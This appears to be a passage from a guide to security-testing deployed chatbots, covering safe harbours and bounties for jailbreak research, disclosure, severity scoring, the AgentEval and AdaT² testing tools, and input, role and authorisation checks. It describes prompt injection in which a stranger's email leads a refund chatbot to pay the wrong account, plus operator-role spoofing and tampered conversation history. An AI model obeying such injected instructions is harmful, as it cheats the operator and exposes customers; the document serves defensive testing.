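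Without a statutory exemption, researchers depend mostly on safe harbours, which are promises by companies not to take legal action over research that follows certain rules. These vary widely in scope. Anthropic's disclosure policy includes one for ordinary technical flaws but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks through a separate channel, but without an express promise not to take legal action over how the researcher found them. By contrast, a July 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" that followed OpenAI's policy, although such reports generally earned no money.

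HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a safe harbour for AI research in January. It covers work such as probing a model's behaviour or getting around its safety rules, which HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research was not written for. HackerOne turns on the older one by default for new programmes, but each organisation has to opt in to the AI one. Adopting it binds only that organisation, so if the provider adopts it and the bookshop doesn't, a researcher has no promise from the bookshop. Adopting it also doesn't add any systems to the list that researchers may test.

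The two sides may also disagree about who decides what counts as good faith. HackerOne's guidance is that an organisation should not decide this alone and can't withdraw protection retroactively. Yet until May 2026 Anthropic ran a disclosure programme on HackerOne that was marked as covered by the older safe harbour. In the programme's own text, Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith. A researcher in a dispute would not have known which text prevailed.

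Anthropic and OpenAI run narrower schemes for jailbreak research, which would not cover someone testing a bookshop's refund tool. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted applicants free access to a version of the model reserved for authorised testing. They can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of requests, if it extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI's similar private programme has doubled its top reward to $50,000.

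### Arguments for and against wider protection

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research into any flaw, including output that the usage policy forbids. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, or at least give researchers a fair appeal.

Their central argument is that the present rules deter researchers rather than criminals, who ignore the terms of service. Researchers who need their accounts for other work avoid the more dangerous subjects or share their findings only within a small circle. Companies invite some outsiders of their own choosing to test, and researchers have the impression that personal contacts help. The evidence for these effects is informal, drawn from conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors acknowledge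 that it leaves out anyone who was deterred altogether.

A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues restated the case for policymakers in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). By then Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic offered some protection or reward for work beyond ordinary security, but none of the seven companies in the original review protected outside research comprehensively. Klyman and colleagues recommend that governments impose safe harbours if companies won't adopt them.

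Providers have reasons to limit testing and reporting. Their terms are meant to deter malicious users, but a researcher's messages can look exactly like an attacker's, and anyone caught extracting dangerous information could claim to be doing research. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can harm customers, so Anthropic asks to coordinate the timing. Providers also have to read the reports they receive, and Anthropic's HackerOne programme reserved the right to close theoretical or false reports generated by scanners or AI.

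These objections are much stronger against the technical safe harbour than the legal one. A court or company can judge good faith afterwards, when it knows whether the researcher reported the flaw or sold it, but a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the conversation is still going on. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse under their own API keys. That would help providers recognise researchers, but an amateur who finds a leak by accident would still have no approval. No company's promise can protect against criminal charges, and in some places it can be a crime to generate certain content even for a test.

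### What goes into a report

A report has to let its reader reproduce the fault. Anthropic asks for one flaw per report, with its type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, proof that it works, the likely impact and any plans to publish. Most of these items would suit a report on any website, but a chatbot's replies vary, so its owner also needs to know how many times the tester tried. A report to the bookshop might contain the following.

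| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 14:05 to 15:20 UTC |
| Endpoint | Support email address, connected to the test copy |
| Settings | Model and temperature unknown; new conversation for each try |
| Trace | All 40 conversations in full, including those where nothing went wrong |
| Tries and successes | 40 tries, 6 refunds |
| Harm shown | £12 credited to an account that had not placed the order |
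| Owner of the faulty part | Probably the shop, because the refund tool accepted the wrong account; the model also followed instructions in an email |
| Plans to publish | After a fix, on a date agreed with the shop |

The trace is the full record of messages and replies, including the unsuccessful conversations, which are needed to show how often the fault appears. Analysts can later use it to calculate a margin of error for the six successes in forty conversations. After a fix, testers can use the same record to run a fair retest.

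OpenAI's safety bounty accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent through third-party text only if they work at least half the time. The bookshop flaw works 15% of the time, so it would not qualify. The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. If each email independently had a 15% chance of working, an attacker who sent five would more likely than not succeed at least once.

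An outsider can often only guess which part is at fault. In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, Pinacho-Davidson (2026) proposes that deployers keep a digitally signed record of every relevant reply, listing the sources the system retrieved, the components involved and the main decisions. With such a record, the shop could look up the time of the tester's email and see which account number the model passed to the refund tool. The signature would make the record hard to alter afterwards. The paper reports no experiment testing the proposal, and detailed logs of customers' conversations would need protection.

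### Disclosure when several providers share a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the owner time to fix it and then publishes. The usual waiting period is 90 days, according to Longpre and colleagues. Anthropic's policy sets no fixed period. The company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but asks researchers not to publish until they have its written notice. A tester working for the bookshop can agree a publication date in the contract.

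A researcher can report a fault in the refund tool to one owner and agree on one deadline. But a jailbreak or injection technique may work on models from several providers, and on every chatbot built on them. Anthropic asks researchers to send each affected organisation a separate report. The providers may need different amounts of time to respond, and as soon as one publishes, attackers can try the technique on the others. The researcher also can't warn every shop that uses the model, because only the provider has the customer list.

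Confidentiality agreements can also restrict testers from warning other providers about a shared flaw. Anthropic's general disclosure policy states that researchers may report similar flaws to other services and that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". But participants in its jailbreak bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from sharing even a resolved jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent. A participant who finds that a technique also works on a competitor's model must therefore ask Anthropic before warning the competitor. It would be better to agree on an exception for such warnings before signing.

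For conventional software, a public CVE number (an identifier in a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities) lets everyone refer to the same flaw. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders find in its products. Weaknesses in a model's behaviour fit the system less well. A CVE entry can list the version that contains the fix, but David C argued that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. If a waiting period ends without a fix, the researcher can warn the public by describing the class of attack and its effects while withholding the exact text of a working attack.

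### Rating severity

A chatbot's owner needs to know which flaws to fix first. Pinacho-Davidson separates severity, the general seriousness of a behaviour, from risk, which depends on where the chatbot is used and by whom. He treats harm that appears in ordinary conversation as especially critical, since it can reach users who did nothing to cause it. He considers harm less severe if it requires a jailbreak, prompt injection or other deliberate manipulation.

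An earlier metric puts numbers on this rule. Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*, count how often a chatbot fails a test and multiply the count by a factor for the effort involved. For a single test, the calculation is roughly

score = *h* × *δ* × *w*

where *h* is the number of failures, *δ* is the effort factor and *w* is a weight for the industry or the users' ages. The factor is 1.1 when nobody provoked the failure, 0.77 when the user simply asked for it and 0.44 when the user needed an advanced technique. In the paper's examples, a chatbot that answers a question about the colour of grass with "Green, you fool" gets the highest factor, and one that insults a user who asked for an insult gets the middle one. If the weights are equal, 20 unprovoked failures score the same as 50 that needed an advanced technique.

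The 2025 paper justifies the discount by the user's share of the responsibility, which makes sense when users manipulate a chatbot into insulting them. This justification fails when a stranger's email makes the bookshop's chatbot reveal a customer's address, because the customer did nothing wrong. The metric scores harm to the organisation, to users and to others separately, but applies the same discount to all three.

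Security specialists would also object that the effort an attack requires is a weak defence. An attacker who expects to make money will do the work, and once one person has found a technique, others can easily copy it. Attackers also look for the most damaging result, whereas customers run into ordinary failures by chance. OpenAI's bounty reflects this view. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language, which would also score lower on the 2025 metric, but pays for injections that reliably make an agent leak a user's data.

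Pinacho-Davidson's rule still makes sense because flaws that need no attacker occur more often. If the chatbot misstates the refund deadline to one customer in a hundred, the shop will mislead people every day. The 2025 metric was also designed for chatbots that mainly talk, and it left out flaws involving system permissions and connections to other software. Once a chatbot can issue refunds, the discount for flaws that require manipulation is reasonable only if the person manipulating it is the only one harmed. In other cases, a report should state the effort and the harm separately so that high effort doesn't hide a serious loss.

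Turning severity into risk requires grey-box knowledge, here of the shop's rules, users and business. The 2025 metric is meant to approximate this knowledge with general weights. Misinformation counts three times as much for users under 18 or over 65 as for those aged 18 to 29. Industry weights are based on each sector's data breach costs and amount of AI regulation, which puts education in the lowest band. But the 2026 paper lists education among the sectors where failures may be most serious, so a general weight is a poor substitute for asking the deployer.

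For the flaw in the sample report, a black-box tester can show that a stranger's email triggers a refund 15% of the time, so a thousand emails would produce about 150 refunds. If the refund tool is limited to £12 per refund, the shop loses £1,800. If the tool has no limit and the attacker chooses £400 art books, the shop loses £60,000. If a member of staff approves every refund to a new account, it may lose nothing.

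## Finding out what the chatbot does by talking to it

Even with permission settled and a test copy of the payment system running, a tester who attacks the bookshop's chatbot without first learning what it does would probably miss some of the most expensive faults. For example, the chatbot might look up the order, state the refund and wait for a "yes" before paying. The tester can't check whether it really waits without knowing that this step exists and which messages lead to it.

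Steps like this are workflow boundaries, points where a chatbot must check something, such as identity or confirmation, before continuing. One such boundary failed at Meta in 2026. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, disclosed that outsiders had exploited a vulnerability in an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts. The bug let them request password resets to email addresses unconnected to the account, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen using AI* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that Meta counted 20,225 people as potentially affected, though a company lawyer cautioned that the true number could be smaller.

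A tester can map a chatbot's undocumented steps by holding ordinary conversations with it. *Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles* (Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo and colleagues, 2025) used language models to talk to the chatbot, built a model of it from the results and used that model to direct simulated customers. The tool, *TRACER*, is free to download. According to its page on PyPI, a catalogue of Python software, it begins with a few confusing messages to learn the chatbot's stock reply to input it can't handle. When that reply turns up later, the tool rephrases its message once and then changes the subject. It maps a pizza-ordering chatbot as a sequence from menu to pizza to drinks to confirmation, and one that answers questions about opening hours and wifi as separate topics in no particular order.

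### Twelve exploratory conversations

Lin and colleagues built AgentEval, the tool behind the service-agent faults described earlier, to test the order of steps as well as find it. It is a black-box tool that can only start a fresh session, send a message and read the reply. Each session leaves a trace,

*σ* = ⟨(*u*₁, *r*₁), …, (*u*ₘ, *r*ₘ)⟩

where *u*ᵢ is the *i*-th message and *r*ᵢ is the reply to it.

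The tool explored three of the agents, which handled airline bookings, shop orders and phone lines, in 12 sessions of up to six messages. The banking agent offered more services, so it got 16 sessions of up to ten messages. A language model called the planner sets the aim of each session, and another, the driver, writes the messages. The first four sessions follow a fixed schedule. In one, the driver asks what the agent can do and what information it needs. In two, it carries an ordinary task through to the end, and in another it repeats an earlier request to see whether the outcome is the same. After that, the planner reads the traces so far and picks something they don't yet cover well.

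In one airline session, the driver poses as a customer who wants to cancel a booking. The agent lists three bookings and asks which one to cancel and why. The driver names one and says that plans have changed. The agent replies that this booking is eligible and asks whether to go ahead. It reports the cancellation only after the driver says "yes". In a second session, the driver picks an ineligible booking, and the agent refuses to cancel it and explains the policy.

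Exploring the bookshop's live service this way would trigger real refunds even before anyone sent a hostile message. Testers therefore need permission and a test copy for mapping, just as they do for an attack. The method also depends on every session starting from the same database, which an uninvited researcher can't ensure because they have no way to restore an order after cancelling it.

### Turning conversations into a graph

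A chatbot can word the same question in many ways, such as "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" A language model therefore reads all the traces and gives these two replies the same label. It labels every message with the customer's action and every reply with the chatbot's activity, such as requesting confirmation or confirming completion.

An ordinary program then builds a graph by counting. Each distinct activity becomes a node. An arrow joins two nodes whenever one activity came directly after the other in some session, and the arrow carries the customer's action in between. The result is

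*G* = (*V*, *E*, *S*, *T*)

where *V* is the set of activities, *E* is the set of arrows, and *S* and *T* hold the activities that opened and ended sessions. In the airline graph, an arrow labelled "confirm" runs from requesting confirmation to confirming completion, and the refusal sits on a separate branch.

This is a directly-follows graph, a standard tool in process mining, which reconstructs business procedures from computer logs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applied the same idea to records of agents at work and used the resulting compact graphs to predict failures and next steps. This is independent evidence that a small graph can capture useful structure in an agent's behaviour.

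AgentEval's airline, retail and telecom graphs, though, averaged between 30 and 43 activities drawn from at most 72 replies, so a typical activity had appeared only about twice. If a request for confirmation came before the cancellation both times, the agent may enforce that order, or the customer may never have tried another. The graph therefore doesn't mark which activities are checks.

The graph can also contain paths that no conversation followed. Suppose one bookshop customer asks about an order, sees its details and gets a refund, while another asks about a gift, sees its details and is refused one. Both conversations pass through the same activity, viewing the details, so the graph includes a path from the gift question to the refund.

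### Writing and running the tests

AgentEval writes up to 50 functional tests, which check that ordinary tasks still work, and up to 50 boundary tests. For the functional tests, a language model reads the traces directly and replays tasks it finds there. In one test, an airline customer asks to cancel a booking because of a change of plan, then asks about a second booking. The agent passes if it refuses to cancel the first booking for a policy reason, says the second is business class and can be cancelled, and offers to cancel it.

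For the boundary tests, the tool goes through the activities in the graph a few at a time and has the language model disrupt the conversation at each one. The simulated customer might leave out a prerequisite, give an incomplete detail, confirm too early or carry on after the task seemed finished. If the activity comes late in a conversation, the test first replays the messages that led there. For the cancellation graph, one test could have the customer say "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation, and another could have the customer insist on cancelling the booking that the agent refused to cancel.

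Traditional boundary testing tries values on either side of a limit, such as a refund request on day 30 and another on day 31. In a conversation, the same message can fall on either side of a boundary depending on what came before it. For example, "Yes, go ahead" should trigger a cancellation only after the agent has described what it will cancel.

Another language model, the runner, carries out each test in a fresh session, adapting its messages to the replies for up to ten turns. A separate judge then compares the trace with the test's written criteria. It returns pass, fail, or, if the conversation never reached the point under test, inconclusive. A full round of boundary testing, including exploration, took from 36 minutes for the retail agent to 1 hour 48 minutes for the banking agent. It needed roughly 1,100 to 2,100 language-model calls, including the agent's own.

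### Results on four service agents

The four agents come from τ³-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service environments with written policies. All four ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. To score AgentEval, the researchers used another language model as an auditor and gave it the source code, policies, databases and tool calls, none of which AgentEval had. They repeated the experiment five times and averaged the results.

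| Agent | Documented behaviours covered by functional tests | Distinct boundaries covered | False-alarm rate in boundary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 95% | 46.0 | 3% |
| Retail | 95% | 42.6 | 4% |
| Telecom | 87% | 38.8 | 4% |
| Banking | 72% | 42.4 | 7% |

These are good results for a tool that starts with no information about the agent, but at the bank the functional tests missed about 13 of the 45 documented behaviours.

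The boundary counts are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many boundaries each agent has. The auditor also treated two tests as covering the same boundary only if they matched in task, rule, kind of disturbance and expected outcome, so two ways of bypassing one confirmation step could count as two boundaries.

Some of the faults would have cost customers money. A retail customer asked to cancel a $360.55 order, gave a reason and then changed their mind when the agent asked for confirmation. The agent had already cancelled the order and replied that it couldn't undo the cancellation. The airline agent priced a flight change using current fares for the booked flights instead of the fares the customer had paid. It quoted $25 extra, but the change cost $83. A single message would not have exposed either fault, because the tester had to get partway through a cancellation or a flight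 change first.

### How many of the failures were real

The false-alarm rate is the share of correctly handled runs that the judge marked as failures. The figures in the table depend on the auditor's labels, which were often wrong about faults. Across the five repetitions, the auditor labelled 69 functional runs and 81 boundary runs as real faults, but the researchers could confirm only 43 of each when they checked them against the policy and the tool calls.

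Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false reports when real faults are rare. Each set of boundary tests contained about two confirmed faults and about two runs that the auditor had labelled as faults but the researchers couldn't confirm. The published averages imply just under two more "fail" verdicts that the auditor had already recognised as false alarms. On that estimate, slightly more than a third of the judge's "fail" verdicts identified real faults.

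In October, largely the same group got a similar result in *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt AgentEval with different language models for the tester and judge. One author reviewed every valid boundary test that the judge had marked as failed and found that 6 of AgentEval's 18 failures were real, again about one in three. The reviewer knew which tool had produced each test, so the check wasn't blind.

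Between 22% and 36% of the rebuilt tool's tests also expected behaviour that did not appear in the agent's instructions, tool code or reference documents. Most of these expectations were common sense, such as asking for a missing detail, but a shop may be happy with a chatbot that finds the detail itself. Someone therefore has to read the failed conversations before they go into a report, preferably someone who knows the shop's rules.

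### Whether the graph helps

The researchers compared AgentEval with three simpler ways of writing boundary tests from the same kind of exploration. The table shows the sum of the averages for all four agents.

| How the tool chose what to test | Distinct boundaries | Failed runs confirmed as faults |
|---|---|---|
| A language model read the traces and chose freely | 150 | 6.4 |
| The tool picked turns at random from the traces | 127 | 7.8 |
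| The language model also got a written summary of the graph | 151 | 4.2 |
| AgentEval went through the graph's activities in order | 170 | 8.6 |

Going through the activities in order covered the most boundaries, but the advantage varied widely. For the airline agent, AgentEval covered 46.0 boundaries and free choice covered 36.4. For the telecom agent, the figures were 38.8 and 38.2, and each varied by several boundaries between repetitions, so that difference could easily be chance. According to the paper's abstract, the graph nearly doubled the airline count, from 12 to 23, a much larger gain than the results tables show.

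The last column is a bigger problem for the method, because random turns covered the fewest boundaries but found almost as many confirmed faults as the graph did. Each repetition found too few faults to establish which approach finds more, and a high boundary count is weak evidence that a set of tests finds faults well.

The planned opening sessions made little difference either. Compared with exploration without the fixed schedule, they raised coverage of documented behaviours by three percentage points for the airline, telecom and banking agents and lowered it by three for the retail agent. These changes are about the size of the variation between repetitions, or smaller.

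### Faults planted on purpose

Because the agents had few real faults, Lin and colleagues also planted some, a technique called fault seeding. They edited one reply in each of 89 recorded conversations so that the agent stated a wrong value or skipped a check. The judge caught an average of 74 of these errors. They then altered the agents themselves and reran the relevant tests. The tests caught an average of 28 of the 32 agents with a changed instruction, but only 17 of the 29 with a tool that returned or saved wrong data.

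The tool faults were hardest to catch in the retail agent, where the tests found 3.4 out of 8. Sometimes the agent worked out the right value from the rest of the conversation and gave the customer a correct answer. At other times it noticed that the tool's result looked wrong and passed the customer to a human, as its policy required, and the judge called the run inconclusive. The agent behaved sensibly in both cases, but no one reading the chat could tell that the tool was broken.

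These detection rates are also higher than a tester should expect in practice. The researchers started from passing tests they had checked by hand, then planted faults that those tests could detect. The experiment measures whether a test detects a fault in what it checks, but not how often the tool would have written a test for that fault.

The October study planted faults in the agents' instructions before running any tests on the faulty agents. The rebuilt AgentEval caught five of eight faults in the airline agent and two of eight in the retail agent, compared with averages of 6.4 and 7.8 in the original experiment. The two studies used different models and different rules for counting a detection, so how the researchers chose the faults doesn't fully explain the gap. But for the three airline faults that AgentEval missed, it had written zero, one and three tests that touched the relevant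 rule. A language model that simply read the traces and wrote tests caught six airline faults and one retail fault, which again leaves the value of the graph in doubt.

### Using the chatbot's own explanations

Agents often explain their rules, especially when they refuse a request. AdaT², the tool that Lin and colleagues introduced in October, collects these explanations and drops the graph. One airline reply, for example, yielded the rule that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. A language model turns each rule into a test, so the expected result comes from what the agent said.

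The tool also has a catalogue of 91 ways to vary a test, such as leaving out a required detail or making two values equal. The retail agent's 126 extracted rules could be combined with these in 11,466 ways, and the tool could try at most 400. It chooses as it goes along, giving each variation *k* the score

*f*(*k*) = *q*(*θ*ₖ) × *q*(*μ*ₖ) × *γ*^*m*ₖ

Here *θ*ₖ is the probability that the variation makes sense for a given rule, *μ*ₖ is its average reward so far, and *q* takes an optimistic estimate of each so that the tool still tries rarely used variations. *m*ₖ is the number of earlier uses, and with *γ* set at 0.5, each use halves the score.

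The reward is highest when the agent passes the test, because a failed test is often badly written. This scoring could steer the tool away from real faults, but the varied tests still exposed 10 of the 12 faults that the reviewer confirmed.

AdaT² did better than the rebuilt AgentEval. The reviewer confirmed 12 of the 15 failures it reported, and it caught all eight planted faults in the airline agent and four of eight in the retail agent. It also ran more than three times as many tests, which accounts for some of the difference. When the researchers compared equal numbers of tests, a language model working directly from the traces covered at least as many boundaries as AdaT²'s basic tests.

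Both tools usually tested only one side of a boundary. In every domain, they covered fewer than a quarter of the documented boundaries from both sides. A bookshop chatbot that refused every refund would pass every test that checks whether it refuses late ones. The tester also needs an otherwise identical request that the chatbot should grant.

### Faults that conversation can't reveal

The researchers planted 29 tool faults that could show up in the chat, which excluded faults that leave the replies unchanged, like the silently altered refund mentioned earlier. The tests caught 17 of the 29, and would therefore catch a smaller share of all tool faults.

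Mistakes the chatbot makes during exploration also carry over into the tests. The airline agent once quoted $100 for two checked bags when the customer's free allowance was six. If that had happened during exploration, AgentEval could have marked a later reply as wrong for correctly offering the bags for free. AdaT² has the same weakness, because an agent that misstates its policy gives the tests a wrong rule.

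The evidence so far comes from simulated service agents with clear procedures and written policies. Lin and colleagues expect the graph to be less useful for an open-ended chatbot, whose conversations may not repeat often enough to form a pattern. Even for the bookshop, it is safest to use a map as a list of questions for the owner. Before the tests run, someone at the shop can read through the extracted rules and prices and strike out the wrong ones. They may also notice that the chatbot never mentioned a check it should make.

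## Testing how the API checks its input

Some of a chatbot's checks run before the model reads anything, so they never come up in conversation. For example, the bookshop's service may reject a message that is too long or has the wrong type of file attached. To find these checks, a tester has to send messages that ought to fail them.

Developers use the term "input validation" for two jobs. Structural validation checks the form of the input, including whether the required fields are present and have the right type, length and encoding. It also checks the role given in the message, any attached files, and how many messages have arrived in this conversation or this minute. Each of these checks has a definite answer. Semantic validation checks meaning. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, uses "semantic validation" for simple cases, such as whether a number falls within a permitted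 range. For a chatbot, it usually means deciding whether a message asks for something the chatbot shouldn't do, and no rule can settle that for every message.

MDN recommends writing checks as allowlists, which accept what is on the list and reject everything else. The bookshop can do this for an order number, which must be eight digits, but not for a complaint about a lost parcel, because nobody can list every acceptable complaint. The alternative is a denylist of known attack phrases, but David C advises caution with these because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways.

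### Why the SQL remedy doesn't carry over

SQL injection is possible when software pastes a customer's text straight into a database command. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which the developer writes with a gap for the customer's text:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`

In a parameterised query, the database parses the command before inserting the customer's input. If a customer enters a command to delete the table where an order number should go, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none, so the developer doesn't have to recognise the attack.

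A chat request also has separate places for the system prompt and the customer's message, but the software joins them into a single run of text before the model reads it, so nothing separates them the way the gap in the query does. The shop also can't simply ban instructions from the message field, because it wants the model to act on instructions such as "Please refund order 12345678."

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with little authority can trick into using its greater authority on their behalf. A developer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The blog post recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the bookshop's model would lose access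 to the refund tool whenever it read a stranger's email. A tester can check that without finding an email that fools the model.

### Classes of input and their edges

Nobody can try every possible message, so testers of ordinary software divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike. If the bookshop accepts messages of 1 to 2,000 characters, the classes for length are empty, acceptable and too long. One message from each class may be enough to show that a check exists.

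Mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of a class, often because a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Testers therefore also try boundary values, which here are 0, 1, 2,000 and 2,001 characters. The table applies both ideas to the bookshop's message field.

| Message | Safe reaction | Warning signs | Basis for the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | An error, or a request to type something | An invented question and answer | The owner chooses between the two |
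| Ordinary, 200 characters | A relevant reply | An error | The chat window accepts it |
| At the limit, 2,000 characters | A reply that uses the whole message | The beginning or end has no effect | A limit the tester has measured or the owner has stated |
| One over, 2,001 characters | An error that gives the limit | Silent truncation, or a server error | The same limit |
| A list where text belongs | An error that blames the request | A server error showing file names or software versions | General rule |
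| Malformed encoding | An error, or visible replacement of the bad characters | A crash, or garbled text in the order record | General rule |
| A role reserved for the operator | Rejection | Acceptance, especially with a change in behaviour | General rule |

MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists many other properties to check, including price, frequency and a file's actual size rather than its stated size. Files need separate test cases. MDN advises sites to accept only the file types they need, limit file size and validate the file name, which is also user input.

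### Filling in the expected column

For a documented API, the tester can take the expected responses from the list of errors and from the schema, which is a machine-readable description of each field. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists code 400 for a badly formed request, 413 for one that is too large (over 128 MB for ordinary messages) and 429 for too many requests. Every error includes a type, a message and an identifier that support staff can look up. A request with a field that the sender hasn't enabled gets the message "Extra inputs are not permitted".

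The bookshop has published none of this, but its service follows web conventions. Status codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem on the server. If a list in the message field produces a 500, the list probably passed the structural checks and caused a failure later in processing. That is a fault even if the error reveals nothing, and an error that shows file names or part of the system prompt also helps an attacker.

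The chat window may stop accepting text at 2,000 characters, which suggests a limit but doesn't prove that the server enforces one. MDN warns that attackers can bypass the web page, so the tester has to send a 2,001-character message directly to the endpoint. If the page shows no limit, the tester can find one by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. If the limit is between one and a million characters, 20 messages are enough to find it exactly, provided the service accepts every message up to that length and rejects every longer one.

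Testers can misread error codes even when they are documented. Anthropic returns a 400 for malformed requests but also when a customer reaches certain spending limits, so a tester who has reached one could record valid messages as malformed. If the API sends a reply in pieces, an error can arrive after a success code. Testers should therefore save the whole response, and send an ordinary message after each rejected one to check that the service still works.

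### Messages that lose their beginning or end

Silent truncation is harder to spot than an error because the customer still gets a fluent reply. If a long complaint ends with "but don't cancel my other order" and the service drops the last line, the chatbot may cancel that order.

Providers handle over-long input in different ways. Anthropic's *Context windows* states that the API returns an error if the input alone is too long for the model. Chat interfaces may instead drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones. OpenAI documents two settings for its Ruby library. By default, an over-long request fails with an error, while the "auto" setting drops items from the start of the conversation. The deployer chooses the setting, and the chatbot's users can't see which one was chosen.

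An API's behaviour can also differ from its documentation. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer sent GPT-5.2 a single message of about 100,000 tokens with truncation set to "auto". The API reported receiving 72,019 tokens, although other participants put the model's input limit at 272,000. Another participant then split 700,000 characters of text in different ways and compared the token counts with truncation off and on.

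| How the text was divided | Tokens, truncation off | Tokens, "auto" |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 136,406 | 72,002 |
| 400,000 and 300,000 characters | 136,414 | 130,465 |
| Two messages of 350,000 characters | 136,414 | 136,414 |

In the second row, the longer message had 77,951 tokens. Cutting it to 72,002 would remove 5,949, exactly the difference between the two counts. The tests therefore suggest an undocumented limit on the length of each message. One participant noted that the API might instead be miscounting tokens and still giving the model the full text.

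A tester can check whether the API truncates long messages by putting one invented word at the start of a long message and another at the end, then asking for both. Models recall details less reliably from long texts, so a word missing from the reply doesn't prove truncation. The tester should repeat the test and compare the results with those for a slightly shorter message.

### Roles and conversation history

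Each message in a chat request is labelled as written by the operator, the customer or the chatbot. Some chatbots keep the conversation in the customer's browser, which sends it all back to the server with each new message. If the server doesn't check what comes back, the customer can alter the chatbot's earlier replies or add instructions under the operator's label.

*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) studied chatbot plugins, which are ready-made chatbots that websites install from outside suppliers. According to a summary by the ACTION Institute, a US research group, 8 of the 20 plugins failed to verify the conversation history, and more than 1,500 websites used them. Three plugins also exposed the system prompt in requests sent from the visitor's browser, so even a black-box tester could read it.

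Eurostar's chatbot had a similar weakness. The service didn't properly verify conversation and message identifiers, one of four flaws that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found, according to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that researchers could manipulate earlier messages in a chat, although the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data.

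A software library can introduce the fault into applications built on it. The security company Aikido reports that Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building chatbots, silently accepted operator messages from callers until version 6.0.170. Any application that passed its users' input straight into the library's message list was exposed. According to Vercel's release notes *ai@6.0.188*, the library now rejects such messages unless the developer allows them.

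A service may return a normal reply even when it has accepted the operator's label on a message. Some provider APIs accept operator messages mid-conversation as an ordinary feature, and AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* notes that the reply doesn't repeat them. With permission, a tester can send a harmless instruction with a visible effect several times with the operator's label and several times without it. If the service follows the instruction far more often with the label, it has probably accepted the label.

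The shop can also make this mistake in its own code. If it greets customers by name, it may paste the name from the account into the system prompt, which lets customers write part of the operator's instructions. GitHub recommends putting such values in a message with the user role. The role influences the model but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in a name, so the shop should also limit the length of names.

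### Authorisation and tool arguments

The service has to check what the sender is allowed to do, even if every message has the right form. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations run on their own servers, lacked this check in two cases. Before version 0.9.0, a logged-in user could continue someone else's conversation by supplying its identifier, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45349*. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59714* (2026) describes a flaw that let users overwrite messages in private channels they didn't belong to. No training or system prompt could have fixed either flaw, because the missing check belonged in the surrounding software.

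Without any documentation, a tester can check whether one user can open another's conversations by starting a conversation from one account and trying to open it from a second. For information that the chatbot looks up, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends querying the search system directly with different users' credentials. If the search system returns another customer's record, it has failed the test, even if the model would not have used that record. An outsider can't run this second test because it requires direct access to the search system.

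The refund tool needs its own checks. When the model sends it an order number and an amount, Anthropic's strict mode can keep those inputs valid against a schema. This ensures that the amount is a number, but it could still be the wrong number, such as £400 instead of £12. The tool has to look up the order and confirm that it belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid. It should take the customer's identity from the login session, since a name supplied by the model may have come from an email.

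For a refund on a £12 book, useful amounts to test are −£12, £0, £0.01, £12.00 and £12.01. A second refund of £12 should also fail, although either refund is acceptable on its own. The tester should send the two requests one after the other and also at the same moment, because a badly written tool may approve both before it records either. An outsider using the chat can try these amounts only by getting the model to request them, so a refusal may come from the model without the tool ever running. The shop can send the amounts directly to the tool.

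### Treating the reply as untrusted

A customer can influence what the model writes, so any system that receives the reply needs protection too. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to other systems. If the model's text goes into a database query, developers should parameterise the query. This works when the model's text only supplies a value in a command that the developer wrote. If the model writes the whole command, parameterising doesn't help, and the database account needs strict limits on what it may do.

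A web page should encode the characters that browsers treat as formatting or program code, so that they appear as plain text. Eurostar's chat window failed here as well, and Donald could get web code into the chatbot's replies. CX Today classes this as self-XSS, meaning that the code ran only in the browser of the person who inserted it. A flaw like this would be more serious if the bookshop stored the conversation and showed it to a member of staff.

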